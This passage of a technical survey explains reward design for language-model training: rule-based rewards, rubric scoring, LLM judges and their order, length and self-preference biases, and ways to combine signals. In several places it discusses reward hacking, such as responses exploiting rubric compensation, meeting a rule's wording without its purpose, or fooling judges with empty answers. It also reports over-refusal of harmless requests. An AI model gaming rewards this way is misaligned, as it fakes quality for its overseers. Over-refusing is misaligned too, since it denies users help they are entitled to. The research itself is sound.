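| Contains an apology | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| States inability to help | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Judges the user | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Contains disallowed content | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Class: ideal | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Class: unacceptable | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Class: disallowed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Rule score | 0.95 | −0.34 | −1.00 |
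| Reward-model score | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Total | 1.45 | 1.86 | 0.30 |
| Total with weights ten times larger | 10.02 | −1.17 | −8.70 |

The rule score ranks the replies correctly, but the lecture has the highest total because the reward model rewards its length and detail. The hinge loss for the polite refusal and the lecture is 1 + 1.86 − 1.45 = 1.41, so fitting would increase the weights. If all three weights grow by the same factor, the loss reaches zero when they are about 2.1 times larger. Increasing them further only reduces the influence of the reward model's score on other matters.

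In the experiment with medium-sized models, the hand-set weights produced refusals in the ideal style only 3 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for fitted weights. Making the hand-set weights ten times larger raised this to 68 percent, but the model then refused 12 percent of harmless requests, about twice as many as with fitted weights.

#### Results

The main experiment compared three models of about GPT-4's size. The first learned from helpfulness comparisons alone. The second also learned from human safety labels. Experienced annotators made these labels by rating four responses to each safety prompt on a scale from 1 to 7. The third used the helpfulness reward plus the rules. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model produced them.

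| Training signal | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. The model trained with rules scores highest, but its lead over the model trained on helpfulness alone is small, partly because 283 of the 353 prompts were harmless. A test on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat separates the models better. Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 rated 86 percent of responses as safe after training on helpfulness alone, 95 percent after training with rules and 99 percent after training with human labels. Training with rules therefore made the model much safer than helpfulness training alone and avoided most of the unnecessary refusals,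 but human labels produced the safest model.

The first version of the human-label baseline refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The team traced this to the comparisons for harmless requests, only a third of which included a refusal as a bad response. They added more such refusals and retrained, and the table shows the corrected model. Safety comparisons made up only about 1 percent of the reward model's data, so even a small imbalance in the labels can have a large effect. A rule that penalises refusals of harmless requests applies to every such refusal, however rare refusals are in the data.

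### Selecting and extracting rules

Mu and colleagues wrote 21 propositions by hand and decided which ones applied to each type of request. Later projects have automated parts of this work.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, used rules to label preference pairs. They had GPT-4 generate 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. Most of these are irrelevant to any given pair, so they picked five for each pair, favouring rules on which the two responses' scores differed most, with a bonus for rules similar to the prompt's topic. They trained a small language model to predict these picks, to avoid scoring every pair on all 100 rules. A larger model then rated both responses on the five chosen rules, and the response with the higher average was labelled as preferred.

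The team used 1,000 pairs labelled this way to further train an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters. Its score on the 740 safety comparisons in the RewardBench benchmark rose from 92.7 to 95.1, the highest on the public leaderboard in January 2025. Labels from five random rules gave 93.3 and labels from all 100 rules gave 93.9, so selecting the rules helped.

The gain was uneven, however. The model got about 19 more comparisons right on questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer, but about 8 fewer on harmless questions with alarming wording. When the team replaced the original human labels on 5,000 of Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs, the overall score again rose, but accuracy on the harmless questions fell from 94 to 90 percent.

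Choosing rules by the size of the difference also does not account for how much each rule matters. If the replies about the tablet differed as much in warmth as in honesty, the method would give both rules equal weight in the average.

AutoRule, the method from Wang and Xiong's paper, derives the rules themselves from preference data. The researchers showed DeepSeek-R1 two responses and the preferred choice, and asked it to explain the preference. They then had it extract rule-like statements from its own step-by-step reasoning and merge the duplicates. From 256 examples this produced 25 rules, such as to address every part of the question or to keep explanations in a logical order. Another language model checks each response against each rule, and with K rules the reward is the share that the response satisfies:

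r_rules(x, y) = (1/K) Σ s_i, where s_i is 1 if the response satisfies rule i and 0 if not

In training, Wang and Xiong multiplied the fraction of rules a response satisfied by 10, subtracted 7.5, and added the result to a reward model's score. With 25 rules, each satisfied rule adds 0.4 points, and the rule reward is positive only if the response satisfies at least 19. A rule that doesn't apply to the prompt counts as satisfied.

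An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on this reward won 21.6 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark, after a correction for response length. The best model trained without the rules won 16.8 percent. The gain was much smaller on test prompts from the source of the rules, where the model beat its own starting point 77.2 percent of the time and the best alternative did so 76.1 percent of the time.

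A good part of the improvement probably comes from a condition that the researchers added by hand rather than from the extracted rules. They instructed the checker to approve a response only if it was concise, whatever the rule. Versions of the method that lacked this instruction, the rescaling or both won 14.5 and 16.5 percent on AlpacaEval, no better than training without rules. The preference data give little reason to emphasize brevity, since the two rules about it agreed with the original preferences least often of the 25 extracted rules, about 67 percent of the time.

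### How a rubric becomes a score

A rubric lets each prompt have its own conditions. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, working from a reference answer. The writer labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and these labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

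r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j, where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if not

Here is how a rubric might score replies A and B about the broken tablet, along with a new reply, C. Reply C apologises and states the shop's terms correctly, but then promises a refund anyway as a special favour.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the refund period is over | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
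| Offers the free repair | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains how to send the tablet in | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acknowledges the inconvenience | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids promising a refund | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted score | | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Score with equal weights | | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With equal weights, A and C tie because each misses one criterion, and the missing apology lowers the reward as much as the false promise does. The chosen weights break the tie, but C still gets most of the available reward because its easy points make up for its serious mistake. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this kind of compensation as a weakness that a model can learn to exploit.

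The wording of pitfalls also affects the score. Gunjal and colleagues phrase them as things to avoid, so a blank reply earns credit for promising nothing and scores 0.9/3.9, or 0.23, about three times B's score. The standard formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead gives pitfalls negative weights, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone and raises any negative result to zero. The blank reply then scores zero, but so does B, because its penalty is larger than its one small credit.

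Some developers give no credit to responses with the most serious failures, so that other strengths can't compensate for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a response gets zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *V-Rubrics* (2026) cancels all credit for a response with a confirmed pitfall. This stops C from making up for its failure, but also gives it the same score as B, even though C at least explains the repair. If a reward requires a response to meet every criterion, all three replies get zero.

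Training favours responses that score above their group's average, so the model learns nothing from a prompt when all the responses to it tie. Finer scoring can break these ties. *ARBOR* (2026) added rubric scores to the training of models that search for information. The rubric separated attempts in 32 to 42 percent of the groups where every final answer had received the same reward. It helped most in groups where every attempt had failed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) addresses ties when the rubric is written, by asking for criteria that still distinguish responses after they meet most explicit requirements. It also lets the judge answer "part" instead of only yes or no.

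A judge's confidence contains useful information too. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, scored each criterion by the logarithm of the judge's probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They then checked how often the total score ranked a whole group of responses correctly, with those that actually met more criteria placed higher. On one dataset it did so for 75 percent of groups, but for only 31 percent when they rounded each score to yes or no. Two responses that meet different numbers of criteria would never tie if every verdict were correct. A single wrong verdict can make them tie, and rounding removes the difference in confidence that might have kept their scores apart.

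With continuous scores, equal weights don't give the criteria equal influence. If a judge's average score rises by 30 when a response meets one criterion and by 10 when it meets another, the first has three times the effect on the total. When Fan and colleagues rescaled every criterion to have the same effect, the share of correctly ordered groups dropped from 75 to 70 percent, partly because a small gap between the scores for meeting and missing a criterion often reflects an unsure judge, and rescaling to widen that gap also magnifies the judge's errors.

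Another option is to learn how sharply each criterion separates good responses from bad ones. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) borrow a model from educational testing that calls this sharpness the criterion's discrimination and also gives each criterion a difficulty. If the judge checks every criterion, the model ranks responses by the total discrimination of the criteria they meet, so two responses that meet the same number of criteria can still get different scores. Training on this reward raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points.

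It is unclear how much effort should go into choosing how to weight and combine the verdicts on each criterion. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) varied only this choice, keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed, and found no consistent improvement. The content of the criteria seems to matter more. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

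Their results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, also suggest that rubrics help, but that much of the improvement comes from supplying expert knowledge in one form or another. A model trained on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10 scored 23.9 percent. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7. Rubrics written without a reference answer gave 32.0, and rubrics written with one gave 35.9, slightly more than the 34.8 for rubrics by human experts. The judge in these runs used the whole rubric to give one overall rating, which worked better than adding up the weights of the criteria met.

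### The case for and against rules

Rules are easier to inspect than a fitted reward model. If a response gets a low score, the developer can see which condition it failed and decide whether the condition or the checker is at fault. Rules are also quick to revise. If the shop extends its refund period to 60 days, the manager can change one line, whereas existing preference labels would still reflect the old terms. Mu and colleagues describe human labelling as a slower cycle of weekly audits and revised instructions, in which a mistake may go unnoticed until after a full training run.

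Rules also need less labelling. The OpenAI team labelled only 518 responses by hand. When they cut the human safety data to the same number, the resulting model did worse than the rule-trained one on both safety and unnecessary refusals. The comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets.

The savings depend on someone knowing what rules to write. Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant people had already agreed on a policy, and their tests measure how well the model follows it. If the policy is wrong, the rule-based reward reproduces the mistake. OpenAI concedes that rules are hard to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, and suggests leaving qualities like coherence to human feedback. It also warns that handing safety checks to a language model can reduce human oversight and amplify the model's biases.

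Rules can conflict. One of AutoRule's 25 rules requires enough detail that the user doesn't need to follow up, while another requires the assistant to seek clarification when the context is insufficient. When a question is vague, a response can't always satisfy both. Because the reward is a simple average over the rules, breaking either one lowers it by the same amount, even when following one of them is clearly better for the user.

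Finally, a response can meet a rule's wording without serving its purpose. A reply that mentions the repair warranty but gets the warranty's length wrong still passes a criterion that asks only for a mention. *MetaRubric* (2026) tries to catch generic content that only appears to meet a criterion by pairing each prompt with a copy that changes one relevant fact, such as a patient's age. If the right advice depends on age, a response that suits both patients equally well has probably missed something. In a small training run in *Autorubric*, the largest gains were on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while some criteria for content and facts remained unmet.

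## Language models as judges that give the reward

Most rubric rewards already use a language model to decide whether a response meets each criterion. Developers can also ask the model to rate a whole response or to choose the better of two.

### From instruction to reward

The developer first writes an instruction. In sample code from *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), the instruction describes the model as an expert evaluator, provides a question and two responses, and requires a brief justification and a verdict in a fixed format. The shop would add its refund and repair terms. A program then extracts the verdict from the judge's answer. The code puts the responses in random order, so its last step is to convert "Response 1" or "Response 2" back to reply A or reply B.

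If the judge prefers response A to response B, the program can store A as chosen and B as rejected, and use the pair to train a reward model or for DPO. To get a numeric reward instead, the program can have the judge compare each response in a group with all the others and use each response's share of wins as its reward.

A judge that scores one response at a time outputs a number directly. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained such a judge to score responses from 0 to 10. If there is a reference answer, a yes-or-no verdict on whether the response matches it can serve as a reward of 1 or 0. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a finer scale of 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match and 4 for an exact match. The judge scores each response twice, with the order of the response and the reference swapped the second time, and a program divides the scores by 4 and averages them.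 For example, scores of 4 and 2 give a reward of 0.75.

The score can also come from the judge's probabilities. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, have the judge write its thoughts about a response, ask it whether the response is good, and take the probability p of the answer "Yes" as the score. They model the chance that a person prefers A to B as

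P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

The predicted preference for reply A over reply B, p_A / (p_A + p_B), equals σ(log p_A − log p_B), so the judge works as a Bradley-Terry reward model whose reward is log p. If p is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, the predicted preference for A is 75 percent.

### Scoring one response or comparing two

Comparing responses in pairs takes many more judgments than scoring each one separately. Six responses to one prompt need six scores, but they form 15 pairs, which need 30 judgments if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Scoring responses separately also removes any effect of their order.

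A judge's marks often disagree with its direct comparisons. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 models as judges on SAGE, a set of 650 questions with six answers each. The answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy version and from one capable model in the hard version. The hard version is closer to reward training, where the judge has to tell apart several samples from the same policy. The marks of GPT-5-Chat, the most consistent model, agreed with its direct comparisons on 78 percent of easy pairs but only 42 percent of hard ones. Ties may explain part of the gap, since similar answers can easily get the same mark.

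### Training a judge

A developer can either prompt an existing model to act as a judge or train a model to judge. Researchers call a judge trained to give its verdict as text a generative reward model.

Supervised training needs pairs with a known label. Write s for the instruction, the prompt and the two responses together, l for the correct label (A or B), and π for the judge. The loss for a judge that gives only a verdict is

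loss = −log π(l | s)

A judge that gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36. If the judge should write its reasoning z before the verdict, training also teaches it to reproduce an example of good reasoning:

loss = −log π(z | s) − log π(l | s, z)

Preference datasets rarely contain such reasoning. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on about 40,500 annotated examples to write a justification for a given label. They used it to add reasoning to a million labelled pairs, and then to 1.5 million unlabelled pairs after the judge had predicted their labels. The finished judge, with 8 billion parameters, scored 85.7 on RM-Bench. A verdict-only judge trained on the same labelled pairs scored 79.2, and an ordinary reward model scored 76.0. The gain can't all be attributed to the reasoning, because only the finished judge also learned from the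 unlabelled pairs.

Reinforcement learning can train a judge using only the labels. The judge writes several reasoned verdicts on one pair, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If three of four verdicts are correct, each correct one gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so training makes the reasoning behind the wrong verdict less likely.

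Whitehouse and colleagues built 22,000 pairs of responses, knowing in advance which response in each pair was better. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. For 17,000 WildChat prompts, a language model wrote the worse response to an altered version of the prompt. One form of their reward requires the judge to pick the better response whichever order the two appear in. They also used the pairs to train a judge that scores one response at a time, which is rewarded if it gives the better response the higher score.

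Developers can combine the two kinds of training. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) first trained the judge to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 707 pairs, then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate verdicts. They compared several judges that started from the same two models, and those that were trained used the same preference dataset, HelpSteer2. The table gives their RewardBench scores.

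| Judge | Llama 3, 8B | Qwen 2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, verdict only | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Prompted, with reasoning | 58.8 | 77.5 |
| Supervised, verdict only | 54.6 | 83.5 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 83.9 | 77.3 |
| Think-J | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Asking an untrained judge to reason made no difference for one model and lowered the other's score by 10 points. Supervised reasoning helped one and hurt the other. Think-J was the best judge in both columns, but its lead over an ordinary reward model was 8 points for Qwen and almost nothing for Llama. The comparison slightly favours Think-J, because the team reported whichever of two reinforcement learning methods had scored higher. Think-J's advantage was clearer with poor data. When the team split HH-RLHF into four groups by label quality, the ordinary reward model did as well as Think-J or better on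 the two cleaner groups. On the noisier groups, the ordinary model's accuracy fell sharply, while Think-J's stayed fairly stable.

Feng, He and colleagues found that their judges trained with GRPO did substantially worse than an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. They attribute this to the reward of 1 or 0, which weights every pair equally, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss gives the most weight to pairs the model still gets wrong. Their method applies that weighting to a judge that reasons, and it beat the ordinary reward model on all three of their test sets. When they removed the weighting from a 3-billion-parameter judge, its accuracy on mathematics pairs dropped from 82 to 62 percent.

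A trained judge can be more accurate than an ordinary reward model, but this seems to require a good training method and perhaps a large model too. In *J1*, the larger judge scored 69.6 on a benchmark that combines Chatbot Arena votes with checkable answers, while the best ordinary reward model in the comparison scored 67.5. But the judge has 70 billion parameters and the reward model has 27 billion. Two DeepSeek models make a fairer comparison, since both have 27 billion parameters and used 237,000 preference pairs. Of these, the ordinary reward model scored 67.5 and the judge scored 62.2.

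### Sensitivity to order

A position flip occurs when swapping the order of two responses changes which one the judge prefers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a common safeguard: judge each pair in both orders, keep the verdict if both orders agree, and otherwise record a tie. Suppose the shop applies this to replies A, B and C, where C states the shop's terms correctly but promises a refund anyway as a favour.

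| Pair | Verdict in the order listed | Verdict after the swap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A | A preferred |
| B, C | C | C | C preferred |
| A, C | A | C | Tie |

In the last pair, the judge picked whichever reply came first. If it had judged the pair only once, the order alone would have decided whether training favoured the honest reply or the false promise. A win earns one point and a tie earns half a point, so A and C get 1.5 points each and B gets none. Swapping the order removed its effect on the scores, but the judge still can't tell A from C.

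A judge can also give the same verdict in both orders and be wrong. A judge that lacks the shop's terms might well prefer B to A both times. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Swapping the order of the answers flipped between 32 and 50 percent of verdicts. When the verdict did not flip, the judges agreed with the benchmark's label only 60 to 69 percent of the time. One judge with 8 billion parameters made 1,068 judgments and gave consistent verdicts on 335 pairs, so each usable preference pair took more than three judgments.

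Larger judges change their verdicts less often when the order of the two answers is swapped, but they still have difficulty with closely matched answers. On SAGE, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7 percent of easy pairs and 25 percent of hard ones, the lowest rates of the 13 models. GPT-5-Chat's rates were 14 and 44 percent. Human verdicts conflicted on 15 percent of easy pairs and 33 percent of hard ones, but different people judged the two orders, so those figures include disagreement between people.

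Developers can't correct for order effects by assuming that judges always favour the same position. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. On a different dataset, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model picked the second response in 91 percent of the cases where its choice depended on position alone.

Some verdicts change even when the order stays the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran two judges ten times with the randomness setting at zero. One judge changed its verdict at least once on about 7.5 percent of items and the other on about 21 percent. Shaik and colleagues saw no such changes when they repeated 100 pairs on their own hardware, so the flips in their tests came from the order.

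Judges are inconsistent partly because their criteria change between pairs of answers to the same question. Feng, Wang and colleagues had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, which cut its inconsistency on the hard set by 16 percent. Combining the verdicts of several models also reduced inconsistency, by 2 to 13 percent. Having copies of one model debate before the verdict usually made the verdicts less consistent.

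### Preference for length and for a judge's own style

A judge has a length bias if it favours longer responses even when the extra text adds nothing. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five responses at a time, and the longer response ranked higher in 53.7 percent of the 149,290 comparisons implied by these rankings. This preference is mild, and some of it may be justified, since a longer answer can be more complete. But training with a small β can magnify it, as it magnifies a fitted reward model's bonus for length.

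Self-preference is harder to measure, since a strong model may rank its own answers highly only because they are good. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines the bias as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a separate estimate of that answer's quality.

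Whether a judge appears to favor its own answers can depend on the measure. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how different judges assessed the same medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 0.32 to 2.94 on the study's rank measure. But the judge that ranked its own answers above 93.7 percent of competing ones also marked them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5. This can happen when a judge is strict and gives its own answers low marks but gives competing answers even lower ones.

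*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews several explanations for why model judges favour their own answers. Judges may recognise their own writing, or they may favour any text that they find easy to predict. One analysis it cites attributes about 90 percent of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. Judges may also favour other models that behave like them, according to evidence cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026). This matters if the judge and the policy come from the same family.

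### Questions the judge cannot answer

If a judge can't solve a problem, it may have to judge a solution by how convincing it looks. Whitehouse and colleagues counted a JudgeBench pair as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders of presentation. Random guessing would score 25 percent. An untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 32 percent, and *J1* training raised this to 42 percent. The same training raised the 70-billion-parameter judge from 49 to 60 percent. DeepSeek-R1, which is much larger and better at solving such problems, scored 69 percent without special training as a judge.

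A judge with a reference answer has less need to solve the problem itself, provided that it uses the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in false reference answers and found that judges often relied on their own knowledge over the reference. A judge could also disregard a correct reference that contradicts a mistaken belief. For example, a judge that has learned that shops usually refund faulty devices might overlook a particular shop's unusual terms. The experiment covered only question answering, so it's unclear how often this happens in other tasks.

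Some judges have also approved answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced this failure with additional training data.

### Agreement with people

The usual argument for judges goes back to the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) recounts that strong judges in that study agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time. Feng, Wang and colleagues cite 63 percent agreement among the humans. Agreement rates depend heavily on how a study counts ties, so these figures don't prove that the judges were more reliable than people.

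More recent studies use Cohen's kappa to measure both how well experts agree with each other and how well model judges agree with experts. Kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and language models decided whether responses to professional questions met criteria from a rubric. Two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59. Three model judges agreed with the experts at 0.54, 0.60 and 0.61, so the better two agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

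A judge did less well in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions with official answers. It agreed with human raters on 88 percent of answers. The reported counts imply a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.74, compared with 0.88 between the two human raters. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that the human raters had accepted, often because it was correct but not specific enough. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which used easier factual questions that leave less room for dispute, a judge given the correct answer agreed with a human annotator on 98 to 100 percent of responses.

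People and model judges can share a mistake, so high agreement between them does not make the judge's score the true reward. A judge can also be highly consistent and still disagree with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study of two small judges whose scores were very repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

### What judges add and what they cost

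Developers can revise a judge's instruction quickly, as they can a written rule, without collecting new preference labels. They can also give the judge a reference answer written for a single question, and they can check its explanation, although the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

Model judges cost much less than people. A full SAGE run takes 19,500 judgments and costs less than $7 with an inexpensive model. Feng, Wang and colleagues estimate that the same work by people on the hard set would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days. Their estimate uses a reading speed of 260 tokens a minute, which implies that those are 24-hour days, equal to about 300 ordinary working days for one person.

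Judges use more compute than a fitted reward model. A reward model processes each response once and outputs a number, while a reasoning judge may write hundreds of tokens before giving its verdict. For a group of eight responses, a reward model needs eight passes, but a judge that compares every pair in both orders needs 56 written verdicts. Sampling several verdicts per comparison and taking the most common one multiplies the compute again, often for little benefit. With 32 samples per pair, the larger *J1* judge's score rose only from 69.6 to 70.4.

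## How developers combine the signals into one reward

Training requires one number for each response, so a developer who has a reward model, a set of rules and a judge must decide how to combine their three scores. Different ways of combining the same scores can rank two responses in opposite orders.

### Weighted sums and their scales

The simplest method is a weighted sum. If r_1 to r_K are the scores from K signals, the combined reward is

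r(x, y) = w_1 r_1(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y)

and the developer chooses the weights w_1 to w_K.

Suppose a customer asks the electronics shop how to connect headphones to a laptop, and the model writes two responses. Response A gives the right steps in a dry tone. Response B is more engaging but leaves out a step that the shop's written conditions require. The fitted reward model can output any number, the rule score is the share of conditions met, and the judge gives a mark from 1 to 10.

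| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Rules | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Judge, 1 to 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Sum of raw scores | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| Judge, mapped to 0 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Sum after mapping | 2.76 | 1.79 |

With raw scores, B wins because the judge favors it by 3 points, while the other two signals favor A by a total of 1.3. Subtracting 1 from the judge's marks and dividing by 9 puts them on a scale of 0 to 1. This cuts the judge's difference to 0.33, so A wins. Giving the judge a weight of 1/9 would have the same effect on the ranking, and A would win with any weight below about 0.43. A developer who adds the raw scores is also choosing weights, probably without meaning to.

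Signals on the same range can still have unequal influence, as with the criteria in a rubric. A judge that gives nearly every response a 7 or an 8 uses only a ninth of its 1-to-10 range. The developer can correct this by standardising each signal within the group of responses to a prompt before adding them, as GRPO does with the total reward. But standardising can also inflate trivial differences. If a judge gives seven responses a 7 and the eighth an 8, the eighth gets +2.65, exactly what it would get if the scores were 1 and 10. With only two responses, each signal gives +1 to the response it scores higher and −1 to the other, so A wins because two of the three signals favour it.

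*CogEvol* (2026), which describes a model that generates lesson slides and interactive pages, puts both signals on a scale of 0 to 5 from the start. The reward for a slide is 0.6 times the score of a judge that can view images, plus 0.4 times the score of a program that checks for faults such as overlapping elements and overflowing tables. A slide that gets 4.5 from the judge and 2 from the program therefore scores 3.5. Any change to the reward changes what a score of 3.5 means, so the team re-scored every model in a comparison whenever they revised the reward.

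### Choosing signals for each prompt

Some signals suit only some prompts. A question about the boiling point of a metal needs a fact check, while a request for a poem of exactly 40 words needs a word count. In a system called RewardAgent, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, add such checks to an ordinary reward model only where they apply:

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i a_i(x, y), summed over the checks chosen for prompt x

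A language model acts as the router. It reads the prompt and a short description of each available check, then decides which ones to run. The fact check lists the claims on which two responses differ, writes search queries about them, gathers evidence from a search engine or from the language model's own knowledge, and scores each response from 0 to 1. Checking only the differences avoids many searches. The other check extracts hard constraints, such as a length limit, writes a short program to test each one, and averages the results. The researchers set λ and all the weights to 1.0.

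In tests on pairs of responses where one is known to be better, RewardAgent chose correctly more often than the reward model inside it. On RM-Bench's chat questions where the wrong answer had the better style, accuracy rose from 35 percent with the reward model alone to 60 percent with RewardAgent. On pairs where the worse response broke just one constraint, it rose from 60 to 78 percent. The fact check and the constraint check each helped mainly with its own kind of error. Without the fact check, the RM-Bench average dropped from 73 to 54 percent, and without the constraint check, accuracy on the constraint pairs dropped from 76 to 60 percent.

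GPT-4o mini ran the checks in these results. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model running most of them, accuracy on JudgeBench's knowledge questions was 53 percent, barely above the reward model's 52. Adding a search engine lowered the GPT-4o mini version's overall score from 72.5 to 70.3, possibly because the search results contained irrelevant material. DeepSeek-R1, prompted to act as a judge with no added checks, scored 69.1 overall, so a strong judge can come close to the combined system's score.

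Developers can also route each prompt to a single signal, for example mathematics problems to an answer checker and requests for poems to a judge. If they train with GRPO, the signals' scales then hardly matter, because GRPO standardises rewards separately for each prompt. Developers instead balance the signals by choosing how many prompts of each kind to include.

### Rewarding responses that are adequate on every count

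A weighted sum allows a very high score on one property to make up for a poor score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, designed a transformation that limits this. For each property i, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, the developer picks a reference response that is just good enough. The transformed reward is

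u_i(x, y) = log σ(r_i(x, y) − r_i(x, y_ref))

and the combined reward is the sum of the u_i.

The formula follows from a definition of the goal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers response y to the reference response y_ref on property i with probability p_i = σ(r_i(x, y) − r_i(x, y_ref)). A response is good on a property if the person prefers it on that property. Let q be the probability that a response is good on every property. The goal is a policy that multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by q^(1/β). The exact solution of the training objective multiplies that probability by exp(u/β), so u must be log q. If the judgments on different properties are independent for a given response, q is the product of the p_i, and u is the sum of the log p_i.

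The paper compares two responses. One beats the reference 90 percent of the time on each of two properties. The other beats it 45 percent of the time on the first property and 99 percent of the time on the second.

| | Even response | Lopsided response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being good on the first property | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Chance of being good on the second property | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Sum of raw rewards, relative to the references | 4.39 | 4.39 |
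| Sum of transformed rewards | −0.21 | −0.81 |

The raw sums are equal, so training on them favours neither response. With β = 1, training on the transformed sum multiplies the odds of the even response by about 1.8.

The transformation works because of the shape of the log-sigmoid curve. Well below the reference, the transformed reward rises almost one for one with the raw reward, so a response gets nearly full credit for improving a poor property. Above the reference, the curve flattens. Going from a 99 percent to a 99.9 percent chance of beating the reference multiplies a response's odds by ten under the raw reward but by only 1.01 under the transformed one. A reward model probably can't distinguish two such responses reliably, so the raw reward puts a large weight on a difference that may be noise.

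Subtracting the reference's score also removes the arbitrary constant that a Bradley-Terry reward model can add to the scores of all responses to a prompt. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and used the estimated 85th percentile of their rewards as the reference score.

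They trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with many different values of β. At every distance from the reference policy, the transformed sum improved both properties together more than the raw sum did. The raw sum usually did worse on one of them, and its results got worse far from the reference policy. One of the evaluators was a larger reward model fitted to the same preference data, so it could miss errors from that data.

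The independence assumption can matter when two responses are close. Suppose one response has a 0.70 chance of being good on each property, and another has chances of 0.55 and 0.95. Multiplying the chances gives 0.49 and 0.52, which favours the second response. But if the people who find the first response helpful are the same people who find it harmless, it is good on both properties 70 percent of the time, while the second can be good on both at most 55 percent of the time. The derivation also covers only Bradley-Terry rewards. For the headphone responses, the developer would first have to turn the judge's marks and the share of conditions met into probabilities.

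### Setting weights from the spread of ratings

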